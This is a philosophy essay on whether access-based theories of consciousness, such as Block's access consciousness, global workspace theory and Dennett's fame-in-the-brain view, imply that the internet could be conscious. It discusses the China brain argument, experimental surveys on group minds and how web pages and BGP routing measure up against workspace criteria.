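# Could the Internet Be Conscious? Access Theories of Consciousness and Large Distributed Systems

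## Access consciousness and the theories built on it

According to access-based theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because its content is available at once to many processes in the system, such as reasoning, memory, and the control of movement and speech. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers developed these theories for the human brain. But the internet also makes information available to many processes, as do corporations and states, which raises the question of whether such systems meet the same conditions and what would follow if they did. Some critics find the idea of a conscious internet absurd enough to discredit any theory that implies it. Whether they are right depends first on which meaning of "conscious" is intended.

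### Two meanings of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use the word for several phenomena and then reason as if it referred to a single thing. Block mainly wanted to distinguish two of these phenomena.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Tasting coffee and having a toothache each feel a certain way to the person concerned, or, as philosophers put it, there is "something it is like" to have them, and any state with this felt side is phenomenally conscious. Block thinks no one can define this without circularity, so he uses synonyms and examples instead.

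Access consciousness concerns what the content of a state can do. On Block's definition a state is access conscious if, because someone is in that state, a representation of its content is

- "poised for use as a premise in reasoning", so that the person can draw conclusions from it;
- "poised for rational control of action", so that the person can act on it for a reason;
- "poised for rational control of speech", which comes roughly to being able to report it.

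The three conditions are together sufficient, but Block does not think all of them are necessary. He wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, so he cannot require speech. He gives speech the least weight of the three, though he grants that a report is often the best practical guide to access. Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise* that "poised" means disposed in a certain way.

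The word "rational" excludes cases like blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter makes them guess whether a line in that area is vertical or horizontal, some of them reliably guess correctly. The information affects their guesses, but Block does not count this as access because they cannot reason from it. In an illustration he borrows from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area.

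Remembering that the last train leaves at eleven is an everyday case of access. The person can conclude from the thought that there is no time for another drink, act on it by getting up to leave, and say it aloud. Block's standard examples are thoughts, beliefs and desires for access consciousness, and sensations for phenomenal consciousness. To illustrate experience without access, he describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. In Block's view, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

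Not everyone accepts that description. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the standard doubt, known as the "refrigerator light illusion". A person who checks for background experience always finds some, but the checking may produce it, just as opening the door turns on the light. Schwitzgebel adds that the opposite error is equally possible, since someone who denies having had the experience may have forgotten it. Block grants that introspection doesn't settle the matter. The drill example does show that the two concepts differ, even if experience and access always occur together in practice.

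In Block's account, access is relative to a system. A state is access conscious because of what a representation of its content does in the system that has the state, and the same content might do a great deal in one system and nothing in another. Block also defines a conscious being by its states, so that someone is access conscious just in case they have an access-conscious state, and phenomenally conscious just in case they have a phenomenally conscious one. The definition of access doesn't mention neurons or bodies, so a network would be access conscious if it had states whose content was poised in the right way.

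*Concepts of Consciousness*, Block's later abridged and revised version of the essay, replaces "poised" with "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action, including reporting. Block made the change because experience is something that happens, whereas being poised is only a readiness for something to happen. David Chalmers had proposed a broader formula, "directly available for global control", which would cover creatures whose forms of control differ from ours. Block resisted it because even a slug might then qualify, by having some machinery that controls its resources. He acknowledges that access comes in degrees and kinds, and he settles partly by choice how much a system must be able to do with its information before "access" is the right word.

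### Global workspace theory

The term "broadcast" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed it into a model of the brain, the global neuronal workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024) describes the theory's parts, and one of its examples, binocular rivalry, shows how they work together.

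In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a picture of a face, say, to a viewer's left eye and a picture of a house to the right eye. The viewer sees only the face for a while, then only the house, then the face again, although neither picture has changed.

According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, or modules, that each handle one kind of task, such as vision, hearing, memory or the control of movement. They work in parallel, without the viewer being aware of them, and together can handle a practically unlimited amount of information. So the visual modules process the face and the house at the same time. The modules all connect to a single shared space, the global workspace, instead of passing their results to one another in pairs.

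This space has a small capacity, so the face and the house compete for it. A content with higher activation is more likely to get in, and other modules and attention can both boost its activation. Attention need not be deliberate. An important signal can break through while a person concentrates on something else. The workspace also favours a single, coherent view of the world, and a face and a house in the same place do not form a coherent picture together.

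Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a content's entry into the workspace "uptake". According to Baars, uptake requires both activation and positive feedback from the modules that receive the content. Without that feedback, the content does not stay in the workspace. Dehaene's group describes entry as "ignition", a sudden change in which the neurons that code for one content become active together while the rest of the workspace falls silent. In the experiment, the neurons that code for the face become active and those that code for the house fall silent.

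The workspace then broadcasts the face to all the modules. Before the broadcast, only the visual modules could use it. Now the viewer can say "a face", press a button, memorize the face, or wonder whose it is. When the house wins, the viewer can use the house in the same ways.

The "attentional blink", like rivalry, is evidence for a bottleneck. When an experimenter shows two stimuli in quick succession, people who attend to the first fail to experience the second, though they experience it without difficulty if they ignore the first. People also seem to need the workspace to combine meanings. Baars pointed out that a word seen unconsciously can make a related word easier to recognise, as "dog" does with "puppy", but that this does not work for compounds such as "potato soup". A large archive that many programs can search would therefore make information available in the way the theory describes,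 but its contents would not compete for entry or be combined once inside.

Theorists disagree about how much of this is essential. Schwitzgebel takes being in the workspace to mean only that information can influence a wide range of cognitive processes, which is much less demanding than the full mechanism of competition, ignition and feedback. Researchers' explicit checklists for a workspace fall between the two in strictness. A distributed system might meet Schwitzgebel's definition without having the full mechanism.

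### Fame in the brain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett kept the idea that conscious contents are widely available, but rejected the idea that they must reach a particular place in the brain. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001) compares consciousness to fame, which a person can gain without travelling to a special location. On Dennett's view, a content becomes conscious by influencing what other areas of the brain do, while staying in the area that produced it. It doesn't have to turn into a special kind of signal, and there is "no King" or inner theatre in the brain to which it must be presented. Dennett's earlier paper *The Message is: There is no Medium* (1993), a reply to several critics, had already attacked the idea of a privileged medium of consciousness.

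In Dennett's account, contents still compete for control of what the body does, much as people compete for fame. The one with the most influence, or "clout", dominates until another displaces it. He also insists that the influence must be actual. In his example, a first-time novelist has a magazine cover at the printer's and a television appearance booked, but never becomes famous because an earthquake destroys San Francisco that week and nobody can think about anything else. Likewise, a content that could have affected the whole system but did not was never conscious.

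Dennett saw that his metaphor of fame fails if taken literally, because fame requires many people who are already conscious, and the theory would then explain consciousness by assuming it. He avoids the regress by requiring an agent's components to be much more stupid than the agent, and their own components to be more stupid still, down to parts that a simple machine could replace. A network of people does not fit this pattern, because its components are people. A defender of network consciousness could still avoid the regress by first explaining each person's consciousness in terms of the brain, but the case is quite different from the one Dennett had in mind.

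Dennett and Dehaene also disagree about whether access comes in degrees. For Dehaene, a content is either in the workspace or out of it, and this is the dominant version of the theory today. Dennett allows a content to be famous in some parts of a system and unknown in others. Schwitzgebel mentions a possible case in which people under some visual illusions report that one of two equal-sized objects is smaller, yet correctly open their fingers to the same width when they reach for each. Information about the objects' true size seems to be available for guiding the hand but not for speech. The disagreement matters considerably for a system with no obvious centre, since applying Dennett's version does not require finding one.

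### What an access-based theory claims

If some content is available throughout a system, an access-based theory might support any of three conclusions about experience. Writers on the subject do not always make clear which one they intend.

The most modest reading, which Block holds, is that workspace theory describes only access. Block points out that Baars presented his book as a theory of experience, including toothaches and mental images of yesterday's breakfast, but then supplied a model of access. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) also treats workspace theory as a theory of access, on which information must be in the workspace to be conscious, but being there may not be enough. On this reading, the theory implies nothing about whether there is anything it is like to be a system, however widely that system broadcasts information.

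Dennett makes a much stronger claim, that experience consists in access. On his view, the wide availability of information is the conscious state itself, not the cause of some further event. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar result from a weaker claim. They interpret workspace theory as saying that presence in the workspace makes information phenomenally conscious, but they need this connection to hold only under the actual laws of nature, and they leave open whether access could occur without experience under different laws. Because they first distinguish experience from access and then argue for the link, Block's charge of confusion does not apply to them. On either view, a large system with the right kind of access has experience.

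Philosophers disagree about where Dehaene belongs. Block cites a 2001 paper by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache as "very explicit" in its use of the access notion. But the paper's abstract, which Dennett quotes, identifies global availability with "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". That wording favours the constitutive reading, and Schwitzgebel observes that Dehaene's later book also treats the theory as an account of phenomenal consciousness. Block may still be right that the experiments do not establish such an account.

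On the remaining reading, access is a sign of experience, whatever experience turns out to be. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, notes that people who think about consciousness often regard the use of information across many domains as one of its central signs, and he gives it some limited weight himself. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a "cautious" interpretation of workspace theory, which concerns healthy human adults, and an "ambitious" one, which would allow modules that compete for a workspace, together with global broadcast, to count as evidence of consciousness in other systems too. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) lists indicators of this sort, four of them from workspace theory. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) go furthest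 in this direction in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, where they treat each indicator as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness, and none as necessary or sufficient.

An indicator of consciousness is only as reliable as the cases used to check it. Chandaria and colleagues point out that researchers calibrated the theories behind these indicators almost entirely on humans and other mammals, which makes it hard to know which features of the human case matter and which are incidental. On this evidential reading, wide access in the internet would make experience there somewhat more probable, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

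### Materialism and functionalism

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes two background views from the philosophy of mind, materialism and functionalism. Materialism holds that everything concrete, including minds, is made of physical stuff, with no soul or separate mental ingredient, so whether a thing is conscious depends only on how its matter is organised. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that fills it. Pain, for example, is a state that tissue damage tends to cause and that tends to cause avoidance, protection of the injured part and calls to the doctor, whether neurons, hydraulics or something else fills that role.

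Access is a functional property, so the constitutive reading amounts to functionalism about experience. A materialist need not accept this and can hold instead that experience depends on the biology of the brain. Block leans that way. He describes the issue as a bet between a computational and a biological conception of the mind, and says that the computational side wins if access and experience are the same thing. Someone on the biological side can accept every claim about how information moves through a network and still deny that fibre-optic cable is the right sort of matter for experience.

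### Which system is "the internet"?

Access is relative to a system, so we can't say whether the internet has it without first saying what we mean by "the internet". People use the name for several things.

In the narrowest sense, the Internet is just the cables, the routers and the protocols, which are the rules for passing data along. A router normally forwards a packet of data according to its address, regardless of the message inside.

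The web, in a wider sense than the usual one of linked pages that open in a browser, consists of the cables and the computers at their ends, with their programs and stored content. Some processes on the web do use content. For example, a search engine indexes a page that another program produced, and a trading program buys or sells based on a headline.

The internet with its users is even larger because it includes the people who read, write and act through the web. It contains a great deal of reasoning and speech, but nearly all of it can already be attributed to individual people.

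Several kinds of organisation run parts of the Internet: network operators, cloud and platform companies, and bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards. Each has members and procedures for reaching decisions, but none runs the whole Internet. What is true of one company need not be true of the network that carries its traffic.

The choice of system changes what counts as access, even for a single message. Suppose news of an earthquake goes online. The bare network carries it as packets like any others. On the web, programs copy, rank and translate it, and thousands of users read it. A cable operator discovers a break in the seabed line and decides to reroute its traffic, while one user cancels a flight. This traveller has reasoned from the news and acted on it, so its content is access conscious in the traveller. Whether it is also access conscious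 in the larger system that includes the traveller depends on what that system, as distinct from its members, does with the news.

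## The argument for a conscious internet and its use against access theories

The earthquake example leaves open whether a large network does anything with the news beyond what its members do. If it does, an access-based theory seems to imply that the network is conscious, by the following argument:

1. Sufficiency: whatever meets the access criteria is conscious.
2. Satisfaction: the internet meets the access criteria.
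3. Entity: the internet is one thing that can have states of its own.
4. Conclusion: the internet is conscious.

Critics of access-based theories add a premise of their own:

5. Absurdity: the conclusion is false.

The "access criteria" are whatever conditions the theory sets, from Block's poised contents to the full workspace mechanism of competition, ignition and broadcast. Sufficiency, Satisfaction and Entity together imply the conclusion, so anyone who accepts Absurdity must reject at least one of them. A critic who uses the argument as a reductio rejects Sufficiency, and the theory with it. But logic alone gives no reason to prefer that choice, and someone who trusts the theory more than the intuition can keep Sufficiency and reject Absurdity instead.

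The entity requirement needs stating, even though it can seem obvious, because information can pass among many things without those things forming a single entity that has it. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) gives the example of the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at one moment. They may tell each other a good deal, but the group lacks the organisation it would need to have beliefs or aims of its own.

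Both premises also have to be about the same system. Satisfaction looks most plausible for the internet with its users, while Entity may look more plausible for the bare network, whose equipment an engineer can list. If the two premises are about different systems, the conclusion doesn't follow for either one.

### Two readings of the conclusion

"The internet is conscious" might mean only that the internet is access conscious. Sufficiency is then true by definition, and the conclusion is modest. List thinks organised groups can certainly be conscious in this sense, which he calls awareness. For example, we can say which facts the FBI is aware of in an investigation. His university goes on vacation, when its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, and it "wakes up" only for an emergency such as a press scandal. He insists such talk is not just metaphorical. Doubting that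 the internet is organised enough to be aware of anything would be an ordinary disagreement about how the internet works, and nobody would abandon a theory of consciousness over it.

On the startling reading, the internet has experiences. The reductio needs this reading because Absurdity isn't plausible otherwise. Sufficiency must then also be read differently, as the claim that whatever meets the access criteria has experience. A critic who establishes the tame conclusion and then ridicules the startling one has switched conclusions partway through the argument.

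The reductio can therefore count against Dennett's view and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, but not against workspace theory read as an account of access alone. List puts the word "phenomenal" in brackets when he states the workspace theory's condition for consciousness, because he finds it unclear whether the theory gives conditions for experience. The reductio also has little force against those who treat access only as evidence of experience, since the probability that the internet has experiences can rise and still be tiny.

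Popular versions of the dispute often leave out access. Science 2.0 discusses an estimate that the world's computers contain about 10^18 transistors, roughly a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had taken the possibility of a conscious internet seriously because of its complexity, and the article's reply is: "If complexity is all it takes, then shouldn't ecosystems be conscious?" That is a fair objection to the view that complexity suffices, but it doesn't affect access theories, which require the parts of a system to make information available to one another in a particular way.

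### Three responses

A defender of an access-based theory can stop the argument early by denying Satisfaction or Entity. Dennett denied Satisfaction in the interview that Science 2.0 discusses. He said the internet had the right sort of connectivity for a planetary mind, but its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme".

Someone who grants both premises can respond in three ways. The first is to accept the conclusion. Davis (2020), in *Extended Minds, Collective Minds, and Group Agents*, takes a similar position on organised groups, arguing that a strong view of group agents implies potentially conscious group minds and that this is not necessarily unreasonable. The second is to reject the theory, as the critics want.

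The third option is to amend the criteria so that the internet no longer meets them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam did something similar when he proposed that pain is a functional state and added a rule to exclude swarms of bees. Block calls such stipulations ad hoc. That objection is fair when the only reason for a new condition is to exclude the problem case. But a workspace theorist who requires contents to compete for a small space took that requirement from experiments on people, and can apply it to the internet without adding a new condition.

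### The nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block had used the same form of argument against functionalism, with a population in place of the internet. His first target was machine functionalism, which identifies each mental state with a state in a "machine table". Each instruction in the table specifies that if the system is in state S and receives input I, it produces output O and goes into state S′.

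Block begins with a robot whose body looks like yours from the outside. Inside its hollow head, the nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the body. Little men work there, each with a single instruction, and a card on the wall shows the current state. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the little men carry out the machine table that describes you, though none of them needs to be clever. The robot is therefore functionally equivalent to you.

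In a more feasible version, Block recruits the population of China, which he puts at a billion, for one hour. Each citizen replaces one of the little men and receives a two-way radio that connects them to the right other people and to the artificial body. Satellites visible to everyone in China display the current state in place of the card.

Block defends this set-up against several objections. He says an hour is long enough because a machine table describes what a system would do with any input in any state, and such a description can be true of something that exists only for an instant. To the objection that a flood of the Yangtze could ruin the simulation, he answers that a bomb could ruin a computer too. The nation would also react very slowly, but Block replies that we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could communicate with them only by means such as time-lapse photography,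 and their slowness wouldn't show that they had no minds.

The nation is set up so that it can be in the state that machine functionalism identifies with pain, whichever state that is. If there is nothing it is like to be the nation, then it can be in that state without being in pain, so pain cannot be that state. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.

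He does not rest his argument on intuition alone. He thinks intuitions about what has a mind are especially suspect, since a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men. We can overrule the intuition about brains because we know that we have both brains and experiences, but we have no such knowledge about the nation. Nor can we infer pain from the artificial body's wincing, because its builders designed it to imitate us, which is enough to explain the wincing.

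Block considers the question of what you would say if an X-ray showed that your own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one instruction. He replies that this is like asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God. Anyone who knows they have experiences and doubts that flea-heads do already doubts that they are a flea-head.

Block's argument rests on the principle that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if we have no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no way to explain the absurdity away or show it to be misleading or irrelevant, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. He admits that his case is vulnerable to anyone who can explain the absurdity away.

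Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the argument by trying to show that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. Nobody can imagine such a crowd, so intuitions about it are weak evidence. The objection is much weaker if each person plays the part of a neuron instead of a line in a machine table, because a human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and a hundred billion people with radios are at least imaginable.

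Replying to Block in *Form, function and feel* (1981), William Lycan was prepared to accept that a group organised in the right way would be conscious. He thought the contrary intuition arises because we picture individual citizens with their radios and miss the pattern they form. A visitor small enough to walk around inside a human brain would have the same trouble. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, says something similar about Leibniz's mill, where an imaginary tourist in an enlarged brain misses the consciousness there because of "too vivid an appreciation of the local mechanisms". If Lycan is right, he has given the sort of explanation that Block said was missing, which would weaken the evidence against experience in the nation without supplying any evidence for it.

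Comparing the nation of China with a machine whose parts are hidden gives Lycan some support. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) describes Harry, a computer with limbs and convincing make-up, whose internal flow of information parallels ours on different hardware. The essay calls someone who grants that Harry thinks but denies that he feels a "chauvinist". Many people would probably hesitate longer to deny feeling to Harry than to the nation of China, although both are stipulated to have our functional organisation. The difference may come from being able to see the nation's parts.

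Block's argument applies less directly to workspace theory. He distinguishes functionalism of the machine-table or common-sense kind from "psychofunctionalism", which takes its account of mental states from scientific psychology, and says his argument counts against psychofunctionalism "to a lesser degree". Two systems can share a machine table but process information differently inside. A billion people could therefore reproduce your table without having any modules that compete for a workspace, and a workspace theorist could then deny that the nation meets the criteria. A critic can repair the example by assigning some citizens to modules and others to the workspace.

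In the repaired version, Satisfaction is true by stipulation. This is the main difference from the internet, which nobody organised to copy a brain, so someone has to find out whether it meets the criteria. A person could accept that the nation of China would be conscious without learning anything about any real network. Schwitzgebel notes that Lycan and others who accept group consciousness in hypothetical cases do not extend their arguments to any existing group. In one respect, though, the internet is the harder case for Block. His remark about mimicry does not apply to the network as a whole, because its engineers did not build it to imitate a person's screams and winces.

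### Do people find group experience absurd?

The judgment that a conscious internet is absurd depends on an intuition that philosophers often take for granted. Researchers have tested how widely other people share it, mostly by asking about corporations.

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published the best-known study in 2008. They gave people sentences about the mental states of a company called Acme Corporation and asked how natural each one sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. Knobe writes in Scientific American that people accepted sentences saying, for example, that Acme "believes that its profit margin will soon increase" and that it "intends to release a new product". People were much less willing to accept sentences that attributed feelings to the company.

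"Experiencing a sudden urge" received higher ratings than Knobe and Prinz expected, so they ran a quick follow-up. Some participants read that Acme was "experiencing" a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, and others that it was "feeling" one. The mean rating was 2.9 for "experiencing", 3.9 for "feeling", and 3.5 overall. Knobe and Prinz concluded that the original ratings might have been high by chance. But the higher rating for "feeling" counts against the view that this word is what puts people off.

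Sytsma and Machery objected to the design because a corporation differs from a person in its behavior, its organization and what it is made of. People may decline to attribute feelings to Acme because they notice these differences, without having any view about whether a group could have experiences. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to describe an individual and a group that functions in the same way, as Block's nation does. Adam Arico found in 2010 that context also considerably affected whether people accepted sentences attributing feelings to a group.

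Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared participants in the United States and Hong Kong, also in 2010. Both populations ascribed experiences to individuals more readily than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. List quotes their conclusion that the intuition against group experience is "to some extent, culturally specific rather than universally held". The result makes it harder to present the intuition as common sense, but it doesn't show that people in Hong Kong believe in group experience, since they also ascribed experiences more readily to individuals.

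Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) argued that people often understand a statement about a group's mental state as a statement about its members. "The company believes that sales will rise" would then be about the managers. If so, even the sentences that Knobe and Prinz's participants accepted are weak evidence that people credit a company with a mind of its own.

Ordinary vocabulary is also a problem. A more recent review, Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, finds that ordinary speakers have no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. "Consciousness" occurs 21,011 times in a large corpus of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many uses of the word just mean being awake. More familiar words, such as "pain", may not mean what philosophers assume either. In one experiment that Reuter describes,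 participants read about an injured soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, and 70.2% preferred the answer that during the battle he has pain but does not feel it. People who separate pain from feeling in this way may also mean something other than experience when they say whether a company is in pain.

Reuter adds that these surveys are not meant to confirm or refute theories such as Dehaene's, and that asking the public about such theories would be futile. But the surveys are relevant to Absurdity when a critic defends it as obvious to everyone. The evidence suggests that people are commonly reluctant to ascribe feelings to corporations, though this varies with culture and wording. It does not show that people have considered the idea of a conscious network and found it absurd.

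### How much should absurdity count?

Even a universal intuition could be mistaken. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should probably accept that the United States is literally conscious, though he calls the idea "utterly bizarre." He points out that cosmology, microphysics and higher mathematics are bizarre too, and concludes that "our sense of strangeness is no rigorous index of reality." He suggests that the feeling comes from a deep prejudice, which he calls "contiguism", against treating things whose parts are visibly separate as single entities. This prejudice may even be built into our visual system. We would probably apply it to the internet, whose parts are spread over several continents.

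The comparison with physics is limited, because physicists came to accept strange claims when experiments and successful predictions left them little choice, and no comparable result supports experience in the internet. Schwitzgebel's other argument seems stronger to me because it concerns the alternatives.

He argues that a materialist who wants to exclude group consciousness will probably have to deny consciousness to rabbits or to intelligent aliens with unfamiliar bodies, which is also strange. He therefore sees no reason to reject a theory just because it implies that the United States is conscious, unless someone has excellent independent grounds for denying that it is.

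The critic does well on the first condition of Block's principle, since nobody has much independent reason to think that the internet has experiences. On the second, Lycan and Schwitzgebel both offer ways to explain the absurdity away. The third is whether we have good reason to believe the theory, and experiments such as those on binocular rivalry and the attentional blink support access-based theories. Block accepts that intuitions give way to well-supported theories, as the intuition that the Earth stands still did. But he can reply that these experiments support a theory of access, while the reductio concerns the further claim that access suffices for experience. There is much less evidence for that claim, so an intuition against it is harder to dismiss.

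List proposes a way to test a theory before relying on it in non-standard cases. He thinks a good principle should first get the clear cases right: humans, chimpanzees and dogs are conscious, while tables, chairs and combustion engines are not. It should do so systematically, without special exceptions, and may overturn our intuitions only in marginal cases and for compelling reasons. List counts groups among the non-standard cases, so he doesn't take it for granted that they lack experience either. He differs from Schwitzgebel mainly in how much a principle must achieve before we should believe its surprising results.

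A critic can use this test to make part of the case without appealing to the internet. In a building's fire alarm system, a signal from one smoke detector may release the doors, recall the lifts, start the sprinklers and trigger a spoken warning. If access required only that information affect many processes, of whatever kind, the alarm system would have access, and on the startling reading of Sufficiency it would have experiences. It clearly has none, which is reason enough to reject so loose a criterion. A theorist can exclude the alarm by requiring that the processes reason with the information, or that contents compete for a limited space. Whether the internet meets such a criterion depends on how it handles information, and intuitions about its strangeness cannot settle the question.

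## Whether the internet meets the access criteria

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most explicit checklist for a workspace, which they wrote to apply the theory to AI systems. They tested conditions proposed by other researchers by asking whether a conscious system could lose each one and stay conscious. Human working memory, for example, holds seven items or fewer. They argue that a person whose working memory grew to ten thousand items would become "superconscious", so a very small workspace can't be essential. They also asked what functions a workspace serves, such as picking out important information and correcting errors, and kept the features that serve those functions.

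Four conditions survive. If workspace theory is true, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a system has experience just in case it meets all of them:

- Modules: the system contains a set of processes that work in parallel.
- Competition: the modules' representations compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace. The activity of the modules affects which ones win (bottom-up attention), and so does the current state of the workspace (top-down attention).
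- Processing: the workspace keeps and manipulates what enters it, and makes it more coherent, both at a given moment and over time.
- Broadcast: the workspace sends the results back to sufficiently many modules.

This list is more lenient than its most influential rival, published by Butlin and colleagues in 2023, which requires a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts to every module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement to broadcast to every module. They imagine a conscious system that gains one extra module, which can send information to the workspace but can't receive any. It seems odd that this addition would make the system unconscious. Their leniency is useful here because a network that fails these conditions will also fail a stricter version of them.

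The checklist should also include Block's three uses of an accessed content (in reasoning, in speech and in the control of action). These concern what happens to a content after it has spread. They exclude the fire alarm because its devices can't reason with the signal.

### The case in favour

Beigi and Heylighen (2021), in *Noospheric Consciousness*, make the fullest case that the web has something like a workspace. The "noosphere" is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's name for a sphere of collective human thought. Beigi and Heylighen treat the people and programs that communicate through the web as equivalent to circuits of neurons, and their messages as equivalent to the spikes sent between neurons. Their "web" therefore includes the internet's users as well as the internet itself.

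Beigi and Heylighen count only part of what is online as conscious: the ideas that people are passing around and discussing. They assign information that nobody is examining at the time to the web's "subconscious". This includes how to treat tuberculosis, which anyone can look up, and the path an email takes to the right address. Their example of a conscious topic, from 2021, is COVID-19. People all over the world were arguing about what spread the disease and how to fight it, so the global brain was "consciously attending" to it, but not to tuberculosis.

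Beigi and Heylighen match the parts of workspace theory to online processes. Social media provide the shared forum where specialised sources contribute ideas. Ideas that support one another gain strength there, while people filter out those that don't fit. Beigi and Heylighen take this mutual reinforcement from adaptive resonance theory, according to which conscious states are patterns of activity that sustain themselves by circulating, and they connect the resulting coherence with integrated information theory. An idea that people repeat and elaborate often enough reaches "ignition" and circulates worldwide for a while in a global working memory. Reflection happens when people question, reject or improve the idea. Once they agree, someone records the result, perhaps on a Wikipedia page about the causes of COVID-19, and it sinks back into the subconscious.

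Their case supports, at most, the claim that the web has access consciousness, not that it has experiences. They want researchers to study global consciousness "not just as a metaphor or as a spiritual ideal", but they describe it as something that people can observe, model and eventually engineer, and the features they match to the web are all functional: circulation, coherence and scrutiny. An abstract for a companion paper, *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021), defines the noosphere as "the conscious level of the web", where people hold global conversations about collective challenges. Those conversations could take place, and so satisfy the definition, even if there were nothing it is like to be the web. To conclude that the web has experiences, one would have to add the claim that access suffices for experience.

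Even as a case for access, the argument is weak on coherence. A workspace settles on one interpretation at a time, as in binocular rivalry, when a person shown a face to one eye and a house to the other sees them alternately. Beigi and Heylighen acknowledge that online discussion often doesn't settle this way. They describe conspiracy theories and rigid ideologies as closed patterns that exclude any inconsistent information, and warn that this closure maintains divisions and prevents "global information integration". During the pandemic, several incompatible accounts of the disease circulated widely at once, each among its own believers. This looks more like many small workspaces than a single large one.

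Tuberculosis is also an awkward case for Beigi and Heylighen. Doctors and researchers discuss it online every day, so COVID-19 in 2021 differed from it in scale. Dennett's version of the theory can allow for that because fame comes in degrees, but Beigi and Heylighen use the language of ignition, which is supposed to be sudden and to exclude competing content.

### A page on a server

A single piece of information makes it easier to see which conditions the internet meets. Suppose a town council posts a web page announcing that a bridge is closed. Anyone with a browser can read the page, and so can any program that requests it, so in a loose sense its content is available to billions of processes. This is probably why the internet looks like such a promising candidate. But until somebody or something requests the page, the server doesn't use that information to divert a bus or correct a map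 that shows the bridge open.

The page is retrievable, in that a process could get the information by searching for it, but Block's definition requires content to be poised, meaning that the system is already disposed to use it where it matters. A driver who knows about the closure takes another road, while one who has an unread newspaper report of it on the back seat may well drive up to the barrier, even though the information was in one sense available the whole way.

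People also store a great deal that they aren't thinking about, and nobody concludes from this that they lack access. But according to workspace theory, a stored memory isn't conscious until it enters the workspace. The council's page is at best like such a memory. Beigi and Heylighen agree on this point, since they place stored pages in the subconscious.

This picture of a passive web may be out of date. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, an earlier review of the idea, the web "now also actively alerts people" to information likely to interest them and gives them personal recommendations. A bus company might receive an automatic alert about the bridge and divert its buses within minutes. The content would then be poised for use by that company. However, personal recommendations are selected for each recipient, so two neighbours may receive entirely different ones. A workspace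 instead sends the same content to all or most of the modules, including those with no prior interest in it.

Programs that reason don't change the result much. A language model running on a server may read the page and plan a delivery route around the bridge. The model has then arguably reasoned from the content and acted on it, but its access to the page doesn't count as the web's access, just as a human reader's doesn't.

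The page also does nothing to meet the competition condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini faced a similar problem with the language agents of "Smallville", a simulated town in which each inhabitant is a program built around a language model. They concluded that the agents were probably not conscious, partly because all of an agent's observations, beliefs and plans go into a single file without having to compete to get in. The web is similar, because publishing a page about a bridge doesn't push out a page about anything else.

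### A route withdrawal

The bare network forwards packets regardless of the messages inside them, so it doesn't use news about bridges. But its routers do use information about the network itself, namely which addresses they can reach and by what path. They exchange this information through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

The Internet consists of many separately run networks, such as those of telephone companies, universities and cloud providers. Each network announces the blocks of addresses that others can reach through it. On 5 December 2026, a weekly report on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list counted 79,972 networks and 1,089,146 routes, as seen from a router in Japan. These figures are for IPv4, the older of the two addressing systems in use.

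APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) describes how routers respond when a fault cuts off one small network. A neighbouring router sends a withdrawal, a message that it can no longer reach the network's block of addresses. Each router that receives the message records it and checks whether it was using the withdrawn route. If it was, it searches the routes announced by its other neighbours and picks the best one. It then copies this route into its forwarding table, which determines where packets go, and announces the change to its neighbours. If no route is left, it sends a withdrawal of its own. The neighbours repeat the procedure, so the information spreads from network to network.

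The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) resembles a broadcast more closely than anything else in the bare network. Huston (2025), in *A Day in the Life of BGP*, calls it a "flooding protocol" meant to give every participating router the same information about which addresses it can reach. The flooding is efficient because most networks lie within two steps of a densely connected core. There is also a kind of competition, because a router with several routes to the same destination prefers the one that passes through the fewest networks, other things being equal.

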